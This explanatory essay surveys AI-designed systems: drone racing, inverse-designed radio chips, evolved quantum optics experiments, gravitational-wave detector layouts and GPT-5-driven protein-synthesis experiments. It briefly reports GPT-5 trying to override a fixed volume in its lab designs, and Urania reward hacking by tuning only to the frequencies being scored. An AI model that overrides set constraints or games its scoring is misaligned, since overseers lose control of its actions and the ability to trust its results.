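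Part of Swift's advantage was physical. It responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and its motion sensor measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second, a quarter as many as the pilots' cameras, and it could not recover from a crash, while the pilots sometimes could.

The rest of Swift's advantage came from its route. In the split-S manoeuvre, a drone flies through a gate, rolls over and dives back through another gate directly below. The human pilots were faster at the beginning and end, but Swift was faster overall because it turned more tightly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people plan about one gate ahead, while Swift's training rewarded it for progress over a longer stretch. The pilots also turned to face the next gate sooner. Swift could turn later because it tracked its position using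 the motion sensor and other features of the room.

Later drones have raced with less of a sensing advantage over pilots. In a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single forward-facing camera beat three former world champions. Researchers can plot the path of such a drone next to a pilot's and see where each gains time. A pilot could then try the tighter split-S, but turning away from the next gate for as long as Swift did would mean flying part of the maneuver without seeing where to go.

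## Wireless chips designed by deep learning

At the end of 2024, a group led by the Princeton engineer Kaushik Sengupta published a method for designing radio chips with AI. People now often quote his remark about the results, "Humans cannot really understand them", as proof that machines can invent devices beyond human understanding. The chips come from inverse design, so there is no robot or controller to interpret. Unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, they don't rely on physics missing from the simulator.

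### Building a radio circuit from templates

A radio chip combines active circuits, such as amplifiers, with passive metal structures, such as antennas, filters and power splitters. The exact shape of a wire hardly matters in most electronics, but the shape of the metal does matter at 100 gigahertz (100 billion cycles a second). A wave at that frequency is about 1.5 millimetres long inside a chip, so a piece of metal half a millimetre across spans a third of a wavelength. Part of the wave reflects off every edge, and the reflections strengthen or cancel one another.

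Engineers manage this with templates, which are familiar shapes with a few adjustable dimensions. One of the simplest connects two parts of a circuit that have different impedances, meaning different ratios of voltage to current. If a wave passes directly from a 25-ohm part to a 100-ohm part, the share of its power that reflects is

((100 − 25) / (100 + 25))² = 0.36

To prevent this, an engineer inserts a strip a quarter of a wavelength long with an impedance of √(25 × 100) = 50 ohms. Part of the wave now reflects from the near end of the strip and part from the far end. The part from the far end travels half a wavelength further, so it cancels the part from the near end. From this, the engineer can also predict that the strip will fail at twice the frequency, where it is half a wavelength long. The reflections no longer cancel there, and 36 percent of the power bounces back again.

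To design a whole chip, engineers choose several templates, try many values for their dimensions, simulate the results and adjust. James (2025), in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*, says this often takes weeks. Templates also limit what engineers can build. According to *Dall-EM*, a later paper from Princeton, templates exist for simple structures that work over a narrow range of frequencies, but many of the more complicated responses have no standard template.

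### A grid of metal squares

Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and their colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras replaced the templates with a grid in which each square is either metal or not. The grids range from 10 × 10 squares for a structure 200 micrometres wide to 25 × 25 for one 500 micrometres wide, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of their paper in *Nature Communications*. The smallest grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and the largest allows about 10¹⁸⁸.

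Fully simulating one pattern means solving Maxwell's equations, the laws of electric and magnetic fields, which is too slow to do for every candidate. The researchers therefore simulated a large set of patterns and used the results to train a type of neural network common in image recognition. Given a pattern, the network predicts how much of a wave entering each port (connection) will come back and how much will leave through the other ports. An evolutionary search then started with 4,000 random patterns, kept those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, changed them at random and repeated the process.

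One simple way to measure closeness is to add up the squared errors. Suppose an engineer wants 90 percent of the power to get through at 30, 60 and 90 gigahertz. Pattern A is predicted to pass 90, 50 and 90 percent, so its error is 0 + 0.4² + 0 = 0.16. Pattern B is predicted to pass 80 percent at all three, so its error is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, and the search keeps B. The error doesn't depend on whether a pattern is symmetrical or looks like a known component, so the search doesn't favor such patterns.

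The method took about six minutes to design a structure 300 micrometres wide, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The 21 days are probably computing time rather than an expert's working time, since The Engineer describes the slower alternative as "conventional algorithms". The six minutes exclude the time spent training the network. *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, a related paper by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, describes a network for 12 × 12 antennas trained on 300,000 quick simulations and 128,000 accurate ones. A search with that network checked about 400,000 patterns, 4,000 in each of 100 generations, in around two minutes. Training therefore took about as many simulations as a single search would have needed without the network. The time saved comes from reusing the network for other antennas, as Karahan and colleagues point out.

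### Do the chips work, and are they better?

The group had chips made in a standard commercial process from some of its designs, including an amplifier that works over a wide range of frequencies. The chips performed about as well as the network had predicted. This matters because a search tends to pick candidates that its predictor overrates, just as the hide-and-seek agents found the errors in their simulator.

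*K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oregon State University and Yale, shows how easily a predictor could go wrong. Adding one metal square to one of the paper's layouts substantially changed how much of the signal got through. Neural networks tend to smooth over such sudden changes, so a search can settle on a pattern that the network predicts will perform very well but that fails in a full simulation. The paper's method runs the full simulator at several points while generating a layout, and again at the end.

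Sengupta also says there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". The Engineer explains that the AI can produce faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the designs did not work, but neither article gives a failure rate. Engineers still set the targets and refine the designs.

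It is less clear whether the chips beat the best human designs. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You reports only that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and in some cases outperformed them.

Liu, Karahan and Sengupta report that the maximum output of an earlier amplifier from the group stayed within a factor of two of its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz. They say this range was wider than that of any other published silicon amplifier for these frequencies with a peak efficiency above 20 percent. The efficiency condition is reasonable, because engineers can widen the range more easily if they give up efficiency, but it excludes some amplifiers from the comparison. The other amplifiers' designers may also have had different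 goals.

Deep learning designed only one part of this amplifier, the network of metal that connects its output to the next component. The comparison fairly supports a record for the whole amplifier, but it doesn't show how much the strange layout contributed. To find out, someone could ask expert designers to make a replacement for that part, with the same space and the same target.

### "Humans cannot really understand them"

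Others have repeated Sengupta's remark in stronger terms. Futurism wrote that the researchers were "not entirely sure" how the chips work. Gautherie (September 2026) still wrote in the headline, *L'IA conçoit des puces que personne ne comprend, mais qui surpassent tout*, that nobody understands them.

In one sense, engineers understand these chips well. They know the equations, and a simulator can calculate the current in every square of metal at any frequency. They can also delete a square in the simulator and see what changes. If each simulation took ten minutes, testing all 625 squares of the largest grid one at a time would take a little over four days.

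Engineers have no rule for these chips like the quarter-wave rule, which fits in a sentence and works for any two impedances. The simulator can predict when a chip will fail, one case at a time, but it doesn't give engineers a principle they can reuse, so they have to run the search again when they need the same kind of part for a different frequency band.

According to The Engineer, Sengupta's reason for the remark is that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, which is too much complexity for anyone to understand. The number of configurations is a good reason why people could not have found the pattern by hand, but it doesn't by itself make the pattern impossible to understand, because an engineer only has to explain the one the search chose. Go also has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, and players can still explain many individual moves.

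Sengupta compared one amplifier's layout to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code", according to Toohey, but some of this strangeness may be accidental. Saha and colleagues stress that many different layouts can produce nearly the same response, and the Princeton search stops at whichever good one it reaches. A tidier layout might do the same job, and one aim of *K-TRAIL* is to find layouts that people can interpret. This may be easy for an ordinary filter, but for an amplifier that covers a threefold range of frequencies, the shortest true explanation may be that reflections from dozens of edges happen to cancel in the right places.

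Nobody seems to have tested whether experts could understand these layouts after serious study. Sengupta's group had little need to try, since it could already simulate and measure its designs. Sengupta's remark is good evidence that the layouts baffle experts at first sight, and co-author Uday Khankhoje confirms this when he says that they run counter to "the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". But it is weak evidence that experts would stay baffled, because it does not describe a team that spent months trying to explain one chip and failed.

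### NASA's evolved antenna

Engineers had relied on a design of this kind almost 20 years earlier. In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), three small satellites that measured the Earth's magnetic field. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had used evolutionary search to design an antenna for the satellites, which looks like a bent paper clip. Each candidate design was a list of instructions for building a wire, such as "go forward this far" or "turn by this angle". A standard antenna simulator calculated how well each wire would send and receive in the directions the satellites needed.

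A contractor had designed a more conventional antenna, made of wires wound in a helix, for the same mission, so the evolved antenna can be compared directly with a human design. Each satellite had room for two antennas. In tests, a pair of the conventional ones reached an efficiency of 38 percent, and a pair of evolved ones reached 93 percent. This comparison is clearer than the one for the Princeton amplifier, although it involves only one human design.

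NASA then changed the satellites' planned orbit, so the antenna had to cover different directions. Lohn and Hornby's team had no rule for the bent wire that they could have used to work out which bends to change, so they changed the score and ran the search again, and had a new antenna in about a month. Lacking a rule did little harm, because the simulator was accurate for wires and they could test the finished antenna on the ground. It would have been a much bigger problem if the antenna had failed in orbit for a reason the simulator left out, because engineers would have had to look for the fault without a general idea of how the shape worked.

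### From single parts to whole circuits

The Princeton group has since automated more of the process. In *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis*, Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2025) combined reinforcement learning with inverse design to produce amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 gigahertz. The group also uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to gradually turn random noise into a layout. Toohey quotes Sengupta as saying that such a model takes about six minutes to deliver a structure ready for manufacture.

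Others are getting similar results. Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California have developed their own method, which also produces layouts like QR codes and takes days instead of months, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* announced a grant of nearly 10 million dollars for a project with several partners, including the University of Southern California.

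AI can also design radio circuits that engineers understand. Nagulu (2026), in *TACS-RF*, had an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 operate the same design software that engineers use. With some human help, it designed a transmitter for 240 to 251 gigahertz. An oscillator runs at 60 gigahertz, the circuit extracts a wave at twice that frequency, another stage doubles it again, and a bow-tie-shaped antenna transmits it. In simulation, the transmitter produces 3 to 4 milliwatts of radio power while drawing 361 milliwatts. Every block has a name and a textbook explanation, so an engineer can follow the whole design. But the agent arranged existing parts, and a new kind of part is more likely to come from the grid of squares.

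A learned search can also arrive at familiar ideas without starting from named blocks. *Alpha-RF* (2026) describes a system that designs radio filters by reinforcement learning, using a neural network in place of the slow simulator. The system's designs exceeded the required performance in several cases, and the researchers found that it had discovered many "expert-like design intuitions". The researchers could recognise these because experts already had them. If the system had also found a useful principle that no expert knew, they would have found it much harder to spot, and might have taken it for an arbitrary pattern.

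## Quantum optics experiments designed by computer

A program that Mario Krenn wrote as a doctoral student at the University of Vienna produced a quantum optics design that had looked impossible. Physicists spent months trying to explain the design and came away with a rule they could apply by hand. Nobody seems to have made that effort for any of the Princeton chips.

### Entanglement and its dimension

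Two photons (particles of light) are entangled when they share a single quantum state. In his account for Dharna and colleagues, Krenn gives the example of a pair that could be both red or both green. These possibilities coexist in what physicists call a superposition, and neither photon has a definite colour until someone measures it. If one photon then turns out red, so does the other. This is two-dimensional entanglement, and a pair that could also be both blue is entangled in three dimensions.

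With three photons, the dimension can differ from one photon to another. Suppose the photons have numbers instead of colours, and four outcomes are possible: 0,0,0 or 1,0,1 or 2,1,0 or 3,1,1. The first photon has four possible values, and each one fixes the values of the other two. The second and third photons have only two possible values each. Physicists write this as (4,2,2). In the laboratory, Krenn's group used the twist of a photon's wave, which comes in whole numbers, instead of colour.

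Although states like this are easy to write down, making them is hard because it is difficult to foresee what a dozen ordinary parts will do together.

### Random experiments from a toolbox

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes Krenn's program Melvin, which designs experiments using parts from the researchers' own laboratory, including beam splitters, prisms, and holograms that change a photon's twist. Melvin placed parts at random in six possible light paths, which allowed about 10¹⁵ arrangements. It calculated the resulting state by substituting symbols. For example, a hologram that adds two units of twist in path a turns every a[1] into a[3]. If the state met the researchers' criteria, Melvin removed unnecessary parts and reported the experiment. In about 150 hours on a laptop, it found 51 experiments that produced different kinds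 of entanglement.

Melvin could also add a successful arrangement to the toolbox and reuse it as a single part. For example, if there were 120 choices for each of 15 positions, there would be 120¹⁵, or about 10³¹, possible experiments. If Melvin had already stored a useful group of five of those parts, it would need to fill only 11 positions, with 121 choices for each. That would leave about 10²³ experiments, roughly 200 million times fewer.

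The researchers tested this reuse on cyclic operations, which turn state 1 into 2, 2 into 3, and so on, with the last state turning back into 1. Melvin found no three-step or eight-step cycle in 250 hours without reuse, but with it found three-step cycles in an average of 90 minutes and eight-step cycles in three and a half hours.

This was inverse design by random search, with no neural network. It produced a list of optical parts and a short formula for the quantum state.

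### Ten dimensions from a limit of nine

In March 2014, Krenn set Melvin to look for more complex entanglement. The program could use two crystals, each of which occasionally turns laser light into a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Krenn assumed that each crystal would make one pair. Three possibilities for each pair give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so he expected the program to rearrange these but never to exceed nine dimensions.

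He came back a week later and found a ten-dimensional state. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that the search took roughly 50,000 processor-hours. It produced 21 kinds of entanglement, and all but the ten-dimensional state stayed within the limit.

The assumption about the crystals was wrong, because two pairs can also appear when one crystal fires twice and the other does not fire. According to *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016), the design used a superposition of three possibilities: each crystal fires once, the first fires twice, or the second fires twice. Two pairs from the same crystal can have the same colour in three ways and different colours in three ways. A ten-dimensional state needs at least ten combinations, and the double firings add as many as 12 to the original nine.

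The extra combinations help only if nothing in the experiment reveals which crystal produced the photons. Otherwise, the possibilities would be separate events instead of one shared state. Melvin's arrangement lined up the light paths so that this information never existed.

Physicists already knew that a crystal could emit two pairs of photons instead of one, but they usually treated this as a nuisance. In 50 of the 51 experiments from the laptop run, one photon's path never mixes with the others, which removes these double emissions from the results, whereas the surprising design uses them.

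### An experiment from 1991

After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from Leonard Mandel's group. In 1991 Zou, Wang and Mandel set up two crystals that could each produce a pair of photons. A pair from the first crystal would leave along paths a and b, and a pair from the second along c and d. With one pair in total, the state is

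(|a⟩|b⟩ + |c⟩|d⟩) / √2

where each bracket stands for a photon in that path, and the plus sign means that both possibilities are present. The group then lined up path b with path d. A photon there could have come from either crystal, and the state became

(|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩ / √2

Its partner was now in a superposition of paths a and c, although nothing had touched it.

Krenn had never heard of this experiment, and the technique was not in the toolbox. The 2020 review says that its authors did not know of it either. That is hard to believe of Zeilinger, because the 2016 paper lists later work on the 1991 idea, including work he co-authored in 1994 and 2014. So the technique was new to Krenn but not to his supervisor, which may be why they identified it within days.

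Melvin's use of Mandel's technique was new in a stronger sense. Physicists already had a common two-crystal source of entangled pairs, from 1999, which the 2016 paper recognises as the simplest special case, but they had not seen it as part of a general method for many photons and many dimensions. Krenn's statement that nobody had connected Mandel's technique with entanglement before is therefore slightly too strong.

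### From one design to a rule

The researchers recognised the technique but did not yet have a general method. To find one, they let Melvin overlap the crystals' paths explicitly and removed its other components, including the beam splitters, and it still found solutions. They then restricted it to the simplest kind of entanglement, in which each photon's polarization (the direction in which its wave vibrates) is either horizontal or vertical. Melvin found an arrangement so simple that they could see the principle and extend it by hand.

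One of their examples uses four crystals and four paths. Crystal 1 sends a horizontally polarized pair of photons into paths a and c, and crystal 2 sends one into b and d. Crystal 3 sends a vertically polarized pair into a and b, and crystal 4 sends one into c and d. The laser is weak enough that more than two pairs almost never appear, and the researchers count only events with one photon in every path. Only crystals 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together, fill all four paths. Crystals 1 and 3, for instance, put two photons in path a and none in d. The four photons are therefore in a superposition of all horizontal and all vertical, although no crystal made an entangled pair.

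Anyone can apply this rule with pencil and paper by drawing a point for each path and a line for each crystal, then looking for sets of lines that touch every point exactly once. Mathematicians call such a set a perfect matching. Krenn came across the connection by counting the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources, which gave 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. He looked these up in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and found that they are the numbers of ways to divide all the lines between 2, 4, 6 or 8 points into perfect matchings. For example, four points a, b, c and d have six lines between them, which divide in only one way: ab with cd, ac with bd, and ad with bc.

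The rule also lets a reader find a problem with the method without running a simulation. The three matchings for four points allow three-dimensional entanglement of four photons. Krenn and colleagues also proposed a five-dimensional version for six photons, with five layers of crystals. The first layer connects ab, cd and ef, the second ac, be and df, and the third ad, bf and ce. But ab from the first layer, df from the second and ce from the third also fill all six paths. Unless something cancelled it, this mixed combination would reach the detectors along with the intended ones, and the result would not be the planned state.

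The method, which the researchers called path identity, therefore meets the standard for explaining a solution. Physicists have since used graphs to find new kinds of interference between photons.

### What worked in the laboratory

Experimenters have built several of the designs. Melvin's first published results included a way to put three photons into a state where all three share one of three values. Finding it took about five processor-hours, and building it took more than three years. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports a Vienna test of the general method. Dharna and colleagues cite three groups that observed some of the predictions from graph theory in 2023.

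Krenn's successor to Melvin, THESEUS, searches over graphs directly. Scientific American reports that he and his colleagues needed days or weeks to understand Melvin's output but could understand THESEUS's almost at once. The graphs show which crystals matter and how they connect, which is much of what a person needs to understand the design.

Such designs can still look wrong at first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a search for a better form of entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed a way to do it in the early 1990s. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt ran a newer program, PyTheus, on the problem, it produced a design that looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it was a mistake. The design was simpler than Zeilinger's and used an idea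 from another area, interference between many photons. Krenn's team confirmed it mathematically, and by December 2024 a group at Nanjing University had built it and shown that it worked.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

Krenn also worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology on much larger instruments that detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. Each LIGO detector in the United States sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

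Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) describe a different kind of search from Melvin's in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, published in *Physical Review X* in April 2025. They started with a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way optical device in the middle and four mirrors around it. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so a program can change the layout just by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers, including distances, laser powers and the weights of mirrors.

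Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel. Each one took a design, usually a good one, from a shared pool and repeatedly adjusted its parameters in whatever direction improved the simulated sensitivity. Other searches removed parts that made no difference. The project used about 1.5 million processor-hours. When the researchers scored designs at too few frequencies, Urania produced detectors that were sensitive at those frequencies but not between them. They stopped this reward hacking by checking 100 frequencies in each range.

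For comparison they used Voyager, a planned LIGO upgrade, and first re-tuned more than 50 of its settings for each kind of signal. Any remaining advantage had to come from a better layout. These are the largest predicted gains:

| Signal | Frequencies (hertz) | Gain in sensitivity over re-tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Broad range, including merging black holes | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
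| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars just after they merge | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

These are peak gains, and the averages are lower. The average is only 1.6 for exploding stars. For merged neutron stars it is 4.1, so a detector could observe them 4.1 times as far away and cover about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space.

The gains are also less certain than those in tabletop optics. The main comparison includes quantum noise and laser noise but not thermal noise. When the researchers calculated this for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities (pairs of mirrors that bounce light back and forth), so they had to lengthen the cavities and optimise again. The broad-range design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page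 from Adhikari's group, says that none of the new layouts has been built. The group suggests testing the main ideas first on a small prototype.

### Which detectors people can explain

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people", a remark similar to Sengupta's about the Princeton chips. But this team went on to study some of its designs. They set each mirror or beam splitter to pass as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if sensitivity barely fell. Adhikari says it then took months to understand one of the simplified designs.

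That design adds an extra cavity, a three-kilometre loop for the light, between the main instrument and the sensor. The paper compares the broad-range layout to a known scheme called variational readout. Laser light pushes on the mirrors, and when it briefly gets brighter it pushes harder, moving them in a way that looks like a signal. Since the brightness caused the movement, a detector that reads a suitable mixture of the two can cancel much of the error. The extra cavity provides a suitable mixture at different frequencies. Adhikari's team traced the trick to principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Urania's design also sends a little light from the cavity back into the instrument, which improves sensitivity at 30 hertz by another factor of 1.4.

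The design for detecting exploding stars contains mirrors weighing just 10 grams, which light can move easily. To explain how the design worked, the researchers ran a test that is possible only in simulation. They made every mirror infinitely heavy, so that light could not move it, and a thousandfold amplification of the signal disappeared. The light and the small mirrors had been acting together as a kind of spring, an effect that physicists knew from simpler layouts.

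The third design the researchers explain in detail, for observing merged neutron stars, is the least intuitive. They gave up half its sensitivity to get a version they could follow. That cuts the volume of space it can observe to an eighth, so a gain of about 69 times falls to about 9. The explained version therefore lacks part of what made the original so good.

The public collection contains more than 50 designs. The team examined several others and found that most shared a layout in which light enters from the far ends of the arms. Many of the individual tricks were still unexplained when Hanks reported on the work for The Debrief. As with the Princeton chips, nobody has reported a long, failed attempt to explain them. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that new interpretation tools will be essential, which suggests that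 analysing the designs one at a time by hand is too slow.

### Three roles for AI in scientific understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, collected stories from dozens of scientists about how computers had helped them understand something new. They adopt the criterion of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. By this standard, discovering a much better battery material would add no understanding if chemists could not use the principle behind it elsewhere.

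They describe three roles for AI. One is a "computational microscope", which shows people things that experiments cannot yet observe, such as how the sugars on the coronavirus's spike protein behave as the protein opens and closes. Another is a "resource of inspiration", which produces a surprising result that people then explain and generalise. One of their examples is path identity, a rule that people worked out from a strange arrangement Melvin produced. The three explained detectors also fit this role, but so far the unexplained ones are more like the battery material.

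In the third role, AI would be an "agent of understanding" that makes the generalisation itself. The researchers had found no example by 2022. They suggest a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student. A referee questions the two separately, in various contexts. If the referee cannot see a difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher has understood the theory.

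A teacher who had only memorised a good textbook might get a student through easy questions, which is presumably why the test requires non-trivial explanations in different settings. But Krenn and colleagues also claim that a machine that truly understands something can explain it to people, even if it is far beyond what experts now know. This is a much stronger claim, and even human experts cannot always explain what they understand. Many Go professionals have only tacit understanding, and the test would miss this kind of understanding in a machine.

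## AI models that run laboratory experiments

Melvin and Urania produced designs without explanations, so physicists had to work out why the designs worked. A large language model can write down its reasons as it goes, as the agents that programmed the robot arms did when they kept notes on each repair. Companies have connected such models to laboratories, where the models propose experiments, read the results and suggest explanations. If the explanations are right, people could understand a discovery as soon as it is made.

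### GPT-5 and the protein recipe

Cell-free protein synthesis is a way to make proteins without growing living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, a liquid containing the cells' protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with building blocks, salts and an energy source. The ingredients interact, so the effect of changing one is hard to predict.

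In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used the language model GPT-5 to look for cheaper recipes for making a protein. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it a reaction has made by its brightness.

GPT-5 designed its experiments one plate at a time. A plate has 384 tiny wells, enough for 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls. A program checked that each design was physically possible, for example that the laboratory stocked the ingredients. Robots in Boston then mixed the recipes, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the light. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry with its observations and hypotheses, and designed the next batch.

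The model had no example recipes or earlier results for the first round, only what it had learned in training. The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates, while the whole project covered about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues reported in 2025. It also produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

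### Where the saving came from

The cost of a gram is

cost per litre of reaction / grams of protein per litre

The older recipe cost 1,676 dollars per litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, which is 698 dollars per gram. The new one yields 3.04 grams per litre at 422 dollars per gram, so a litre must cost about 1,283 dollars. The mixture therefore became 23 percent cheaper per litre while its yield rose.

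GPT-5 was responsible for only a small part of the savings. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the older recipe's cost. The new recipes used less of both, but the amounts were the same in every recipe, and GPT-5 worked on the other ingredients. The cost of those ingredients fell from 60 to 26 dollars per gram of protein, or from about 144 to 79 dollars per litre of mixture. By this arithmetic, GPT-5's choices account for about 65 of the 393 dollars saved per litre.

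GPT-5's larger contribution was probably to the yield, since a mixture with less lysate would usually make less protein. But people worked on the yield too. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Results improved sharply in the next round, but so much had changed at once that it is impossible to say which change mattered most. The comparison with the older recipe also relies on Olsen and colleagues' published figures. Running that recipe with Ginkgo's own lysate and DNA would show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's ingredients.

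Staff also wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought some that GPT-5 had requested. After GPT-5 wrote in its early notes that supposedly identical wells gave very different results, people changed the stock solutions so that the robots could measure them more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists this need for human oversight among the project's limitations.

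Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. On one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, so the plate produced no protein. On the other, GPT-5 tried to override a fixed volume to fit in more of its chosen ingredients. The team then added a rule against this to the checking program, much as the fusion researchers had to specify which coils their controller should leave alone.

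### Were the recipes explained?

OpenAI reports that people had not tested these low-cost mixtures in this set-up before. The individual ideas were less new. Early on, GPT-5 noted that the ready-to-use nucleotides from which the reaction builds RNA were a major expense, and suggested cheaper substances that the reaction could convert into them. Several of these substances had been central to the savings that Olsen and colleagues achieved, but GPT-5 had not yet received their paper. It had reasoned its way to a sound idea that specialists already had, though it may have picked up parts of it from older papers in its training data.

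After the last round, the researchers asked GPT-5 what it had learned. It concluded, among other things, that adding more of a cheap buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, pays for itself by keeping the reaction from failing. In the fifth round, recipes without added buffer had a median yield of 0.057 grams per litre, compared with 0.177 for those with a large amount. GPT-5 also recommended spermidine, a small molecule found in living cells. In the sixth round, recipes with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine stabilising RNA and the machinery that reads it. Smith and colleagues say such explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

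They are right to be cautious, because GPT-5 chose which recipes got which ingredients. Suppose spermidine has no effect, and that ten good recipes yield 0.3 each and ten poor ones yield 0.1. If GPT-5 adds spermidine to eight of the good recipes and two of the poor ones, the recipes with it average 0.26 and the rest average 0.14. The gap in the real data is about the same. Spermidine may still raise yields, but only a comparison that changes nothing else can show this. The cheapest recipe contains no spermidine, and only three of the six best recipes contain it.

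These recipes worked in 2026 before anyone had confirmed why. This gap in understanding is ordinary, because chemists know what each ingredient usually does and can test the explanations. For example, if the buffer helps by controlling acidity, a different buffer that holds the same acidity should help about as much.

The explanations are also incomplete. The researchers tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins. Six showed up clearly in a standard test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Steady acidity should help all 12, so GPT-5's explanation for the buffer doesn't predict which will fail.

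For the first three rounds, the team also had a language model act as a lead scientist and grade each design and its justification. The top recipes came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without grades. This is only weak evidence that good reasoning didn't matter, because each grade covered a whole plate, while success depended on one recipe out of 78. The grades had also helped decide which plates the robots ran.

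### Proteins designed by GPT-6

A newer model has designed the proteins themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory tests of minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many medicines also work by attaching to a protein.

OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and marked where the minibinders should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote code that built suitable shapes. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then chose the amino acids, the chemical units that make up a protein. Two other models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened out weak candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the designs. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322, or 10.9 percent, showed evidence of binding, with 18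 hits for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19 percent that the specialised model RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper. The comparison is rough because the hit rate depends heavily on the targets, as OpenAI's results show. An unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion, by 43.7 to 27.8 percent, on a benchmark for designing proteins around a given feature, but a computer scored that test.

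Anthropic's model Claude had a higher hit rate in a similar project. Of its 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27 percent) bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one hit. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, stresses that Claude did this by running specialised design models already used in the field. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, explains that the instructions contained the practical knowledge needed to run such a project but did not specify a binding site or a sequence for any target. Claude supplied the judgement of an experienced user of these tools, whereas GPT-6.2 did one of the tools' jobs itself.

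GPT-6.2's reasons concern the protein itself. For IL-7Rα, it first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. A biologist can read such a plan and object to it, which is impossible with a network that turns random noise into a shape. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news item, quotes OpenAI as writing that the models' reasoning and code "suggest they draw on math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge".

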